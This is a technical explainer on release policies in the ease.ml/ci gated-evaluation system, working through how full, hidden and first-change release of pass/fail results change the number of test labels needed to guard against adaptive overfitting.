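# How much to tell developers about test results: full, hidden and first-change release in gated evaluations of AI models

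## What a gated evaluation is and how its results reach the developer

A gated evaluation tests a machine-learning model on data its developer cannot see, and the result determines whether a new version of the model is accepted. The developer may be a person, a team or an automated agent. The test owner, the person or team that holds the data, sets the pass mark and decides how much of each result to tell the developer. Developers improve a model by finding out what worked, so they have good reason to want every result. But each result reveals a little about the hidden data, and a developer who acts on enough of them can end up with a model that does better on the hidden examples and no better on anything else.

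*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) gives the test owner three policies for releasing test results. Under full release, the developer learns each pass or fail immediately. Under hidden release, the results go only to a third party. Under first-change release, the developer learns each result until the outcome first changes, and the test owner then replaces the test set. The policies differ in how many labelled test examples they require and how much guidance the developer gets.

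### Training, development and test data

Machine-learning practitioners usually divide their labelled data (inputs paired with the correct answers) into separate sets. A model learns from the training set. The developer uses a development set, also called a validation set, to compare versions, choose settings and look at mistakes, as often as needed. The test set is kept out of this work and used to estimate how the model will do on new inputs. Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that "anything goes on the training set", but statistical theory calls for the test set to be locked away.

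Scores on the development set tend to overstate a model's performance, because the developer picked the version that did best there. This does little harm as long as a separate test set gives a more accurate score. But a gated evaluation uses the test set on every new version, so the test set can gradually become a second development set.

### The workflow of ease.ml/ci

In continuous integration, a software engineering routine, programmers often merge their changes into a shared code base, and each change triggers an automatic run of tests. Renggli and colleagues adapted this routine to machine learning. In their system, the test owner first writes a short script that sets the condition a new model must meet. The system uses the script to calculate N, the number of labelled examples the test needs, and the test owner supplies them. The developer then commits a model to the shared repository,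 and the system runs it on the test examples and produces a pass or a fail.

A condition can refer to three quantities: *n*, the accuracy of the new model; *o*, the accuracy of the old one; and *d*, the share of predictions on which the two differ. One of the paper's example scripts has these settings:

| Field | Setting | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| condition | n − o > 0.02 +/− 0.01 | The new model must beat the old by two percentage points, measured to within one point |
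| reliability | 0.9999 | The accepted chance of a wrong measurement is 1 in 10,000 |
| mode | fp-free | A result too close to call counts as a fail |
| adaptivity | full | The developer learns each pass or fail at once |
| steps | 32 | The test set has to serve for 32 model versions |

The system calculates N because test owners are often bad at it. The designers found that even experienced engineers at large technology companies sometimes had no idea how big a test set they needed for a given reliability. The system also counts how often the test set has been used and raises an alarm when the budget of steps runs out. The test owner then supplies a new set and can give the old one to the developer as development data.

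Ease.ml, the project's software library, encrypts the test data to keep it hidden and can email results to users. Its documentation includes a warning that developers can overfit to a test set (tune a model to chance features of that set) even if they see only the outcome of the test conditions. Karlas, Interlandi and colleagues later built a version that works with existing machine-learning development tools and described it in *Building Continuous Integration Services for Machine Learning* (2020).

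### Why a reused test misleads

Take a test set of 100 examples and 20 models that are all equally good, each of them right on 80% of the inputs it could ever meet. On a particular 100 examples, such a model gets 80 right only on average. About one model in twelve will get 86 or more right by chance. If the 20 models make their mistakes independently, there is an 81% chance that at least one of them reaches 86, and the best of the 20 scores about 87 on average. A developer who keeps that model and reports its score has overstated its accuracy by seven points without doing anything dishonest. On 100 fresh examples the model would most likely fall back to around 80. (Models from one developer tend to share many of their mistakes, so in practice the gain from picking the luckiest would be smaller than this.)

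This kind of selection has affected public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by users' votes, and according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few favoured companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, the variants had an average score of 1,200, and testing 20 of them raised the highest score by about 50 points compared with no private testing.

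A developer who learns only whether each model passed, and never sees a score, can still raise the score through luck. Suppose a model passes only if it gets more of the 100 test examples right than the last model that passed. The lucky model from before got 87 right. The developer makes a small random change to it, which leaves its true accuracy at 80% but corrects a few answers on the test set and spoils a few others. If the new version fails, the developer discards it. If it passes, it must have corrected more answers than it spoiled, and the developer makes the next change to that version. The number of right answers among the passing models can only go up, to 88, then 90, then 91, while true accuracy stays at 80%. A fresh model with 80% accuracy would reach 91 about once in 430 tries. The developer who builds on each pass gets there much sooner, because each new version keeps most of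 the lucky answers from the last one that passed.

Statisticians call such a developer adaptive because the next model depends on earlier results from the same test set. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the problem this causes for any holdout, a set of data kept out of training. Once an analyst changes a model after seeing its holdout score, the model depends on the holdout data, and the score no longer shows how well the model will do elsewhere. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) likewise treats a test score as trustworthy only while the model is independent of the test set.

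### How many examples a trustworthy result takes

A test owner who wants a guarantee against lucky results must choose three numbers. The error tolerance, ε, is the largest acceptable gap between measured and true performance. The failure probability, δ, is the acceptable chance that at least one measurement is off by more than ε, so reliability is 1 − δ. The step budget, H, is the number of model versions to be evaluated on one test set.

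For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality connects the first two numbers with the size of the test set. If the N test examples are independent draws from the inputs the model will face, and the developer fixed the model before the test, then

P(measured accuracy − true accuracy > ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives the form that Renggli and colleagues use for a quantity between 0 and 1:

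N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

Testing one model once, with a tolerance of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 (δ = 0.0001), requires N = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) = 9.21/0.0002, or about 46,000 labelled examples.

This figure depends far more on the tolerance than on the reliability. Widening ε from one point to three divides N by nine, to about 5,100. Making δ ten times smaller adds only 11,500 labels to the 46,000, because N depends on δ only through a logarithm. By the same formula, a test set of 100 examples has a tolerance of 21 points at the same reliability, which also shows why the lucky model could look so good.

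The formula is one-sided, so it limits the chance of a measurement that is too high or the chance of one that is too low, but not the combined chance of either error. Covering both directions replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and raises the number of labels to about 49,500. Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious. In the example with 100 test examples, it limits the chance of a score at least six points too high to 49%, when the actual chance is 8%. So 46,000 labels are enough for the one-sided guarantee, and a sharper method may need fewer. For some common conditions, Renggli and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by up to two orders of magnitude, partly by using the agreement between successive models on most inputs.

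Most tests involve more than one measurement. By the union bound, the chance that any of several errors happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent. The condition *n* − *o* > 0.02, for instance, depends on the accuracies of two models, so the basic version of ease.ml/ci gives each measurement half the tolerance and half the failure probability. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, this requires about 198,000 labels, more than four times as many as measuring one accuracy.

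The same rule applies when choosing the best-scoring of several models. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the best score, because picking the best biases it. The solution in lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (UBC) is to make sure that all the measurements are accurate at once, because then the best one is accurate too. For H models, a test owner can do this by allowing each measurement a failure probability of δ/H.

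That argument only works if the list of models does not depend on the results. An adaptive developer chooses each model in response to earlier results, so the guarantee has to cover every model that could follow from any feedback history (a sequence of passes and fails). The required size of the test set therefore depends on what feedback the developer receives.

### The three release policies

In the ease.ml/ci script a single field, *adaptivity*, sets the policy.

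With the flag *full* (full release), the system tells the developer immediately whether the new model passed. Of the three settings, this is the closest to ordinary continuous integration. It also lets the developer accumulate lucky results step by step, as described above, so the test set has to be large enough to keep the results reliable.

With the flag *none* (hidden release), the system accepts every commit and sends the real result to an email address that the test owner has named in the script. The paper's example is "none -> xx@abc.com". Since every commit goes into the repository, the gate has to come later, when somebody who has read the emails decides which version to use. The guarantee depends on the developer having no access to the mailbox. Renggli and colleagues note that the test owner and the developer can in practice be the same team, and for such a team hidden release would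 mean very little. A developer who can see which versions go into service also learns something about the results, even without reading the emails.

With the *firstChange* flag (first-change release), the developer gets every result until the test first passes (or, in the opposite case, first fails). The test set then goes out of use, and the test owner has to provide another.

### Results too close to call

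Each measurement has an error margin of ε, so some results are inconclusive. Under the condition *n* − *o* > 0.02 +/− 0.01, a measured gain above three points shows, at the stated reliability, that the true gain exceeds two points, and a measured gain below one point shows that it does not. If the measured gain is between one and three points, the true gain could be above or below two, and the *mode* field determines what the system does.

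The "false-positive free" mode, *fp-free*, counts an unclear result as a fail. A model that passes has almost certainly met the condition, but some models that meet it will fail. A model with a true gain of two and a half points, for example, will usually fail even though it meets the condition. The "false-negative free" mode, *fn-free*, counts an unclear result as a pass. A model that fails has almost certainly missed the condition, but some inadequate models will pass. If the condition is an accuracy above 80% with a tolerance of one point, a model with a true accuracy of 78.5% can pass. "Free" is a slight exaggeration in both names, since the excluded error can still occur with a probability of up to δ.

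The choice of mode is separate from the choice of release policy, though the designers of ease.ml/ci had typical combinations in mind. Colyer (2019), in *Continuous integration of machine learning models with ease.ml/ci*, a review of the original paper, lists them:

| Purpose of the test | Condition | Release policy | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quality above a floor | n > c | hidden | fn-free |
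| Make each version better than the last | n − o > c | full | fp-free |
| Release only after a significant improvement | n − o > c | first-change | fp-free |
| Keep predictions stable between versions | d < c | full or hidden | fn-free |

A quality floor is paired with *fn-free*, which may surprise a cautious test owner because this mode lets doubtful models through. An owner who needs passing models to meet the floor would have to switch to *fp-free* or set the floor higher.

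### What each side pays

The test owner has to supply the labels. Renggli and colleagues found that many of their users could reasonably provide 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 model versions, which is about a month's work at one commit a day. Two to four engineers can produce that many in a day if each label takes two seconds. The 46,000 labels needed for a single model at one-point tolerance would use up most of a month's allowance. In slides on the system, Renggli and colleagues assume a slower ten seconds per label, which means 46,000 labels would take one person 16 working days.

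Under hidden release, the emails reporting failures go to someone other than the developer, who loses guidance as a result. This loss is harder to quantify. Colyer asked how the developer is supposed to know that the model needs more work, and he doubted that such a test was good for much beyond guarding the final release. His objection has force, although the developer can still use the development set to see which changes seem to help. But the developer has no sign of whether those gains carry over to data they haven't tuned on, and can spend weeks building on an improvement that exists only in the development set.

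## The cost of hiding every result and of releasing every result

Developers lose guidance under hidden release, but it needs fewer labels than full release because the guarantee has to cover fewer models. With a budget of 32 steps, the guarantee has to cover 32 models under hidden release and more than four billion under full release, since full release has to allow for every possible feedback history.

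### The bound for hidden results

Suppose a developer submits H models and learns nothing about how any of them did. The developer could then have written down the whole list before the test owner drew a single test example. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each model, and the union bound allows each measurement a failure probability of δ/H. Putting δ/H in place of δ in the formula for one model gives

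N = ln(H/δ) / (2ε²).

In an example from the ease.ml/ci paper, a model must have an accuracy above 0.8. The test allows a tolerance of five percentage points (ε = 0.05), a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 (δ = 0.0001) and 32 steps, with one model tested at each. Since ln(32/0.0001) is 12.68 and 2ε² is 0.005, the test owner needs 2,536 labels. Testing only one model would require 1,843, so the other 31 add 693.

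The designers are unclear about one condition of this bound. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021), which restates the argument, justifies the bound on the grounds that "the H models are independent". Models from one developer rarely are, since each usually starts from the last one and shares most of its mistakes. The union bound still holds, provided the models are independent of the test set. Blum and Hardt (2015) state this condition correctly in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, where they require the classifiers to be "fixed independently of the sample". A developer who submits 32 nearly identical models without seeing a result meets the condition. Models trained on a leaked copy of the test data would violate it, even if they came from 32 teams that had never met.

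The condition lets the developer adapt to other data. A developer who tries 500 settings on the development set and submits the best one has chosen it without any knowledge of the test examples, provided the two sets were drawn separately. The submission counts as one of the H models, no matter how many settings the developer tried.

No reporting method can remove the ln H term in general. Blum and Hardt proved that any method of reporting the best result so far has a worst-case error of at least a constant times √(ln k / n) for k models and n examples, even when the models are chosen in advance. A test owner who wants an error of ε therefore needs on the order of ln(k)/ε² examples, and the bound for hidden results grows in the same way.

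### The tree of feedback histories

Under full release the developer sees each pass or fail before building the next model, so the list no longer exists in advance. A tree of possibilities does. Take a budget of three steps and a developer who starts with model A:

| Step | Results so far | Model the developer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | pass | B |
| 2 | fail | C |
| 3 | pass, pass | D |
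| 3 | pass, fail | E |
| 3 | fail, pass | F |
| 3 | fail, fail | G |

The test results determine which three of these seven models the developer submits, so nobody can know the three beforehand. But the developer's way of working fixes the list of seven in advance, regardless of the test examples. The test owner can therefore apply the union bound to all seven. If a test set gives accurate results for every model in the tree, it also does so for the three the developer submits.

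With H steps the tree holds 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(H−1) = 2^H − 1 models. The result of the last one leads to no further model, because the test set then goes out of use. Renggli and colleagues round the count to 2^H, which changes nothing noticeable at 32 steps. Each measurement gets a failure probability of δ/2^H, and the bound becomes

N = ln(2^H/δ) / (2ε²) = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

For the example with an accuracy floor of 0.8, H ln 2 is 22.18 and ln(1/δ) is 9.21. Dividing their sum by 0.005 gives 6,279 labels, about two and a half times the number for hidden results. The ratio does not depend on the tolerance ε, which enters both formulas in the same way.

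A test owner could avoid the tree by drawing a fresh test set for every model. Knowing old results would then do no harm, because they carry no information about new examples. But 32 sets of 2,536 labels make about 81,000 labels, almost thirteen times as many as full release needs on a single set. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) made the same comparison in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, for ten models at one-point tolerance and 99% reliability. Fresh test sets would take 380,000 labels, and one shared set would take 38,000 if no model depended on earlier results. Releasing each pass or fail on the shared set would take about 61,000 by the same method. In slides on ease.ml/ci, Renggli and colleagues call the union bound over all histories the "most trivial approach" but "not that bad".

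### What the tree assumes about the developer

The count of 2^H − 1 holds for a developer who always reacts to the same feedback history in the same way. Renggli and colleagues assume a deterministic or pseudo-random developer, and Blum and Hardt assume a deterministic one "for simplicity". Real developers are also swayed by moods, new papers and impulses, but the bound still holds if these influences are independent of the test examples. A developer who chooses at random could make all the coin tosses in advance. Each series of tosses would then lead to its own tree of 2^H − 1 models. The bound holds for every tree, so it also holds for a developer who picks among the trees at random.

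It matters more that the developer learns only the passes and fails. If a log file shows the measured accuracy, the developer can react in more than two ways at each step, which adds branches to the tree that the formula leaves out. An error message that quotes a test example is worse. Hubis and colleagues' system, ease.ml/meter, tells developers how far their validation data have drifted from the hidden test data. They encrypt the test set so that only the labellers can decrypt it, but they still have to assume that labellers and developers do not communicate outside the system, for instance by emailing the test set.

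Within these limits the bound is pessimistic. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* gives as its main limitation the assumption that the developer is an adversary trying to overfit to the hidden test set, which most developers are not. A developer who has already planned the next three changes will submit them whatever the results, so the tree does not branch at those steps. However, the test owner rarely knows this beforehand and so cannot safely use fewer labels.

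Keeping developers from learning each other's results can make the tree smaller. If two developers share a test set and take 16 steps each, there are then two trees of 65,535 models instead of one tree of four billion, and the accuracy-floor example needs about 4,200 labels rather than 6,279. Hubis and colleagues claim a saving of this kind when one developer continues from the other's checkpoint. That seems too generous, because the saving requires a starting point that doesn't depend on the first developer's results. The checkpoint does depend on them, so a different feedback history would have given the second developer a different model to start from.

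### The price of one more result

The two formulas grow at very different rates as the step budget rises. With the tolerance and reliability of the example, the test owner needs these numbers of labels:

| Step budget | Hidden release | Full release | Fresh test set for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,258 | 2,951 | about 18,000 |
| 32 | 2,536 | 6,279 | about 81,000 |
| 128 | 2,813 | 19,587 | about 360,000 |
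| 365 | 3,023 | 52,442 | about 1.1 million |

For a budget of eight steps, hiding the results reduces the number of labels needed by less than a quarter, and few test owners would keep results from developers for so small a saving. For a year of daily commits, the reduction is 94%.

Under full release, each additional step doubles the number of possible models and requires the same number of extra labels, ln 2/(2ε²). This is 139 labels at a tolerance of five points and 3,466 at one point. Under hidden release, going from 32 steps to 33 requires about 6 more labels at five points and 154 at one point, and every further step adds fewer. At ten seconds per label, telling the developer one more pass or fail result adds 23 minutes of labelling at five points and nearly ten hours at one point.

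By the same arithmetic, a test owner who plans for hidden release and then releases the results can test far fewer models at the stated reliability. The 2,536 labels are enough for 32 models if the results stay hidden. With released results, a tree of five steps already contains 31 models, so the same labels are enough to test only five.

First-change release avoids most of this branching, because developers test another model on the same test set only while the outcome stays the same. This particular proof requires 139 labels for a released result, but fewer may be enough, since some statistical corrections are less wasteful than the union bound.

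### Conditions that compare two models

A floor on accuracy is the cheap case. A condition such as *n* − *o* > 0.02, with its two accuracies to measure, takes more than four times as many labels. Renggli and colleagues calculated the size of the test set for a range of tolerances and reliabilities, all for 32 steps:

| Reliability | Tolerance | n > c, hidden | n > c, full | n − o > c, hidden | n − o > c, full |
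|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1,615 | 5,358 | 7,012 | 21,984 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 40,355 | 133,930 | 175,282 | 549,581 |
| 0.9999 | 0.05 | 2,536 | 6,279 | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| 0.9999 | 0.025 | 10,141 | 25,113 | 42,782 | 102,670 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 63,381 | 156,956 | 267,385 | 641,684 |

With a tolerance of five points, every entry in the table is within the 30,000 to 60,000 labels that many users could supply. With a tolerance of one point, which the designers considered important for many critical applications, every full-release entry exceeds that range, even at the lower reliability. Hidden release at one point stays within the range only for the accuracy floor at 99% reliability, and at 99.99% the accuracy floor needs slightly more than 60,000 labels.

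Tolerance matters more than usual when comparing versions, because a new version may well improve on the last by only a point or two. If a test measures the gain to within five points, almost every such result will be too close to call, so the feasible entries for *n* − *o* are of little use to a developer who makes small improvements.

### When successive models mostly agree

The table assumes the worst case for how the two models' predictions relate. In practice, a new version often gives the same prediction as the old one on most inputs, which makes the difference in their accuracy vary much less from one test sample to another.

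Give each test example a value of +1 if the new model is right and the old one wrong, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the measured gain, *n* − *o*. If the models disagree on at most a share *p* of inputs, at least 1 − *p* of the values are zero, and the variance is at most *p*. Hoeffding's inequality ignores this, because it looks only at the range from −1 to +1. Bennett's inequality uses it:

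P(measured gain − true gain > ε) ≤ exp(−N p h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

When ε/p is small, p h(ε/p) is close to ε²/(2p), so the required number of examples is roughly proportional to *p*. Limiting disagreement to 10% therefore cuts the number of labels to about a tenth.

The exact calculation at ε = 0.01 and *p* = 0.1 starts from h(0.1) = 0.00484, so p h(ε/p) is 0.000484. Under hidden release,

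N = ln(4H/δ) / (p h(ε/p)),

which is about 29,000 labels for 32 steps at a reliability of 0.9999. The factor of 4 leaves room for errors in both directions and for a mistake in checking the disagreement itself. Under full release 2^H replaces H, and Renggli and colleagues put the number at 67,000. The corresponding entries in the table were 267,385 and 641,684. In their slides Renggli and colleagues follow the same kind of condition through three stages at a reliability of 0.999. Fresh test sets would need about 7.5 million examples, the union bound over feedback histories brings this down to 609,000, and Bennett's inequality to 63,000.

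The test owner must check that the two models disagree on fewer than 10% of inputs, but this takes no labels. The system runs both models on the same unlabelled inputs and counts how often their predictions differ. If they differ too often, the new model fails. Part of the saving therefore comes from restricting what the developer can submit. A new architecture that corrects 12% of the old model's predictions and turns another 3% from right to wrong would be a large improvement, but this test would reject it. Raising the limit to 20% would admit it, but would require about 57,000 labels under hidden release and 133,000 under full release.

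Bennett's inequality also reduces the number of extra labels needed for each further released result. For a comparison at one-point tolerance, each further result requires about 13,900 more labels under Hoeffding's inequality, but only about 1,400 under Bennett's if the two models disagree on at most 10% of examples.

### Labelling only the disagreements

An example on which both models make the same prediction contributes zero to the measured gain, whatever the correct answer is, so nobody needs to label it. The system can run both models on a large unlabelled sample and send labellers only the examples on which the predictions differ.

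For a single commit with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.1, the sample needs ln(4/δ)/(p h(ε/p)) examples, or about 21,900. At most a tenth of them need labels:

labels per commit = ln(4/δ) / h(ε/p) = 2,188.

In their slides, Renggli and colleagues compare 2,200 labels per result with 15,000 under Hoeffding's inequality, assuming that unlabelled data are free. At ten seconds per label, 2,200 labels take about six hours. Where inputs are scarce, as with patients who have a rare disease, the 21,900 examples may be harder to find than the labels.

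This formula does not include H. Its guarantee covers one commit, on examples the developer has learned nothing about. Extending the guarantee to 32 commits requires a further decision.

The test owner could draw a new unlabelled sample for each commit. The release policy then makes no difference to the number of labels, because results on old samples give developers no information about the next sample. But the failure probability of 1 in 10,000 applies to each commit separately and can add up to 32 in 10,000 over 32 commits. Bringing the total back to 1 in 10,000 takes about 2,900 labels per commit. Even without that correction, at 2,188 labels per commit, 32 commits use about 70,000 labels and 700,000 inputs, compared with 67,000 labels for one complete test set under full release. Drawing new samples spreads the labelling over the month, and a team that stops after ten commits needs labels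 for only ten, but a team that uses all 32 steps saves no labels.

Alternatively, the test owner could keep one sample for all 32 commits. The sample-size calculation then has to account for the number of commits again. If the developer sees every result on a sample of only 21,900, the union bound on the probability of error exceeds 100% at the fourteenth commit and guarantees nothing. The sample has to grow to about 67,000 inputs, with up to 6,700 labels for a single commit. Labels can be reused, though, so the total number of labels can never exceed 67,000 and may be far lower if successive models disagree about the same difficult cases.

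Colyer reports that labelling only the disagreements cuts the number of labels needed tenfold, on top of the tenfold cut from the other optimisations. That is right for one commit, but over a whole step budget the reduction depends on how much the disagreements overlap between commits, which the formula does not cover.

### What a developer can do without results

Others share Colyer's doubt that developers can work without results. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* says it is good practice to use a test set only once or to hide it from the developer completely, but that both are often impractical in machine-learning development.

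A pass or fail result does not show developers what to improve, such as whether the model struggles with long sentences or with blurred photographs. Developers find that out through error analysis, in which they go through the development set examples that the model got wrong. Hidden release withholds one bit per model and does not affect error analysis.

That bit is useful to the developer because it shows whether an improvement on the development set carries over to other data. The development set becomes a worse guide to this the more often the developer uses it. When the designers replayed eight versions of an emotion classifier through their system, the developer believed that the eighth was better than the seventh. It was better on the development set but not on the hidden test set, and the system would have chosen the seventh. A developer who never learns this may build a ninth version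 on the eighth. The gate protects users by holding back the worse model, but the developer still loses time.

The labels that hidden release saves can make up for some of this. In the accuracy-floor example, it saves 3,743. The test owner could add that many examples to the development set, where the developer can read every one. For error analysis, they would probably be more useful than 32 pass-or-fail results. They would be less useful as a check on overfitting, because the developer would soon be tuning on them too.

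Under hidden release, the test owner can still publish all 32 results, along with the examples, once the test set is out of use. The guarantee still holds if the next test set is a fresh draw. A team that commits every day then waits up to a month for its results. A team revising a mature product can probably wait that long, but a team still choosing between two basic designs could waste most of the month.

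### Leaks through visible decisions

Hidden release sends the results to someone who is expected to act on them, and those actions can reveal the results to the developer. Suppose a manager reads the emails and puts each passing version into service the same evening. The next morning, the developer sees which version is running and knows the result. The developer now has as much information as under full release, although the *adaptivity* field is still set to "none". If the test owner supplied 2,536 labels based on that field, the guarantee covers five models rather than 32.

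Praise, a postponed launch or a request to "have another look at the last version" can also reveal a result. In the mathematics, a result that the developer infers counts the same as one that arrives by email. The calculation depends on how many different things the developer could have observed and whether they could have influenced the next model.

A manager who acts less often reveals less about the test results. Suppose the developer submits 32 models in four batches of eight, and the manager puts at most one version from each batch into service, where the developer can see it. After each batch the developer can observe nine outcomes: one of the eight versions goes live, or none does. The first batch contains eight models, the second could be any of nine lists of eight, the third any of 81 and the fourth any of 729. That makes 6,560 possible models, and the accuracy-floor example needs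 about 3,600 labels, which is 1,100 more than for complete secrecy and 2,700 fewer than for full release. In return for the extra labels, the developer gets useful guidance every eight commits.

A single decision made after the last model has been tested does not make the test less reliable, because no later submission on that test set can use it. A manager who wants to hide results and still act on them can therefore wait until the step budget runs out, then choose the version to release and retire the test set on the same day.

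Labelling only the disagreements can also leak test information to the developer. After each commit, somebody has to read up to 2,188 test examples, all of them inputs on which the latest change made a difference. In a small team, the obvious person to label them is the developer, who would then know far more than a pass or fail. Neither bound would then apply.

### Matching the policy to the purpose

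Renggli and colleagues collected the purposes for which their users test models and numbered them.

F1, a floor on quality, is paired with hidden release. This suits a test that a model must pass before going into production, where the person who approves the model needs the result and the developer can manage without it. The number of labels needed does not by itself force the choice, since releasing 32 results at a tolerance of 2.5 points takes 25,113 labels, which most users could supply. Hiding the results can instead improve precision. With 60,000 labels, the tolerance is about 1.0 point for hidden results and 1.6 points for released ones. An owner whose floor leaves a comfortable margin would do better to tell the developer the results.

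F2 requires each version to beat the last. It is paired with full release because the developer is trying to improve the same quantity that the gate measures, and cannot sensibly take the next step without knowing whether the last one succeeded. This combination also needs the most labels, at 641,684 for one-point tolerance. F2 on its own is therefore infeasible at the precision that small improvements require.

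F4 limits how many predictions may change between versions, and the designers allow its results to be either hidden or released. The required number of examples follows the same formulas as for an accuracy floor, but the examples need no labels, so hiding the results reduces only the number of unlabelled inputs needed. Hiding them also conceals little, because the developer can run the old and new models on any inputs at hand and estimate how often their predictions differ.

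F5 combines several conditions, most often F2 and F4, which together require the new model to be better than the old one without differing from it too much. F2 determines the policy because it is the part for which the developer needs feedback. F4 limits the disagreement between the models, which reduces the number of labels needed to 67,000. This figure assumes that the developer gets a single pass or fail for the whole condition. If the system also reveals which part failed, each step has three possible outcomes (too many changes, too little gain, or a pass), and the number of labels rises to about 93,000 when the same examples serve both checks. The developer could have learned most of that extra detail without any labels by comparing the two models on unlabelled inputs before submitting.

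## The cost of releasing results until the first change

Under first-change release, the developer learns every result immediately, as under full release, yet each test set needs only as many labels as under hidden release. The disadvantage for the test owner is that a test set can go out of use long before its step budget runs out.

### Why reported fails need no extra labels

Under the rule Renggli and colleagues describe, the developer commits a model and the system tests it. If the model fails, the system reports the failure, and the developer can submit another model to the same test set. If the model passes, the system reports the pass and sends the test owner an alarm that a new test set is needed, and the old set is not used to test any more models. If no model passes, the set stays in use until the step budget runs out.

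While a test set is in use, the developer has seen only fails from it. In the three-step tree of feedback histories, a developer who starts with model A submits C after one fail and G after two. The other four models (B, D, E and F) come after a pass, when the test set is no longer in use. With H steps, the tree shrinks from 2^H − 1 models to H, one per step. The bound is therefore the same as for hidden release, and the accuracy-floor example (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.0001, H = 32) again needs 2,536 labels.

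The developer could even give the test owner an ordered list of all 32 models before the test begins. The owner would test the models in order and stop at the first one that passes. The outcome would be the same as if the developer had waited for each result, and the list does not depend on the test examples.

The developer learns something about the test set from the pass, but too late to use it on that set. The passing model was already on the list, so its result is as reliable as the others. The developer will probably build the next model on the passing one, but the next model will be tested on new examples.

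First-change release interrupts the kind of lucky gains that brought a model with a true accuracy of 80% to a score of 91 out of 100. The version that scored 88 would be the last one tested on that set. On a fresh set, it would most likely score about 80, and the developer would need to get lucky again to raise the score.

First-change release saves labels only if every fail looks the same to the developer. If the system, in *fp-free* mode, also reports whether a fail was clear or too close to call, each step has two outcomes after which testing continues, and the tree again has 2^H − 1 models. The test set then needs 6,279 labels, as under full release, and is still retired at the first pass.

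### What counts as a change

Descriptions of the rule differ on when a new test set is needed. Renggli and colleagues define the flag as giving the developer results until the "first time that the test passes (or fails)", but their step-by-step version and proof cover only a pass. Colyer writes that the system requires a new test set "as soon as the result changes from the previous run". The step-by-step version and Colyer's wording agree if the first result on a test set is a fail. If it is a pass, the step-by-step version requires a new set after that one model, while under Colyer's wording the set stays in use until a model fails.

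If the first result can be either a pass or a fail, every later step has two possible histories, all passes or all fails. The test owner then has to cover 1 + 2(H − 1) = 2H − 1 models. For H = 32, this raises the number of models from 32 to 63 and the number of labels from 2,536 to 2,671.

The extra 135 labels are worthwhile when most models pass the test. Suppose 95% of commits clear a quality floor. If the owner replaces the test set at each pass, almost every commit uses up a whole set, which takes about 2,400 labels per commit. If the owner waits until the result changes, a set lasts 16 commits on average, which takes about 165 labels per commit. An owner who knows beforehand that passes will be common can also decide to replace the set at the first fail. This again leaves only one possible history, and the set needs only 2,536 labels.

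Colyer's "previous run" could also mean a run on the old test set. A new set introduced after a pass would then be retired at the next fail, which is usually its first result. If 7% of commits pass, this reading raises the number of labels per commit by about three quarters. The comparison should therefore restart with each new test set.

### How long a test set lasts

Whether first-change release is cheaper than full release depends on how often models pass. Suppose each commit passes with probability q, independently of the others, and the owner replaces the set at the first pass. The average number of commits that a test set judges is then

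(1 − (1 − q)^H) / q.

Without a step budget the average would be 1/q. The term (1 − q)^H is the chance that all H models fail, and it accounts for the sets that reach the end of their budget. Dividing the size of the test set by this average gives the number of labels per commit in the long run. For the accuracy-floor example:

| Share of commits that pass | Average commits per test set | Labels per commit |
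|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.5 | 92 |
| 3% | 20.8 | 122 |
| 7% | 12.9 | 197 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 508 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1,268 |

Full release needs 196 labels per commit and hidden release needs 79, regardless of the pass rate. First-change release needs fewer labels than full release only if fewer than about 7% of commits pass, or roughly two in a month of daily commits.

The tolerance does not affect this break-even point, because it enters both formulas in the same way. At 99% reliability, the break-even point rises to about 10%, because each test set needs 921 fewer labels under either policy, which is a larger share of the smaller set. With a step budget of 365, the break-even point falls to about 5%.

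The comparison makes first-change release look slightly better than it is, because the failure probability of 1 in 10,000 applies to each test set. A team that uses three sets in a month takes that risk three times. Holding the risk to 1 in 10,000 for every 32 commits lowers the break-even point to a little over 6%.

All these figures assume a constant pass rate, which few projects have. A young project may pass its tests often and a mature one seldom. A team that passes 13% of the time in the first half of its commits and 1% in the second half averages 7%, but it needs about 213 labels per commit rather than the 197 it would need at a constant 7%. The extra labels it uses when passes are frequent outnumber those it saves when passes are rare. If it began with full release and switched to first-change release when passes became rare, it would need about 144 labels per commit. Passes can also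 come in clusters. A new architecture might bring three improvements in three days, and each would use up a test set.

A team can reuse retired test sets as development data, which offsets part of the labelling cost if the team would otherwise have paid for more of that data. The same saving applies to the labels used under full release, so both policies become cheaper and the break-even point does not change.

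First-change release has a slight advantage in timing. At a 7% pass rate, the developer receives 2,536 examples about every 13 commits, instead of 6,279 after 32. At a 50% pass rate, though, the developer would receive about 40,000 examples over 32 commits, probably more than anyone could use for error analysis.

### Retiring the test set at a later pass

Ease.ml/ci has no setting between replacing the test set at the first pass and keeping it for the whole step budget, but Renggli and colleagues' argument extends easily to one. Suppose the owner retires the set at the k-th pass. The developer can then submit a model only after a history with at most k − 1 passes. Before step i there are C(i − 1, j) histories with exactly j passes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Summing over all steps, and over j from 0 to k − 1, gives

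C(H,1) + C(H,2) + … + C(H,k)

models to cover. For k = 1 this is H, the count for first-change release, and for k = H it is 2^H − 1, the count for full release.

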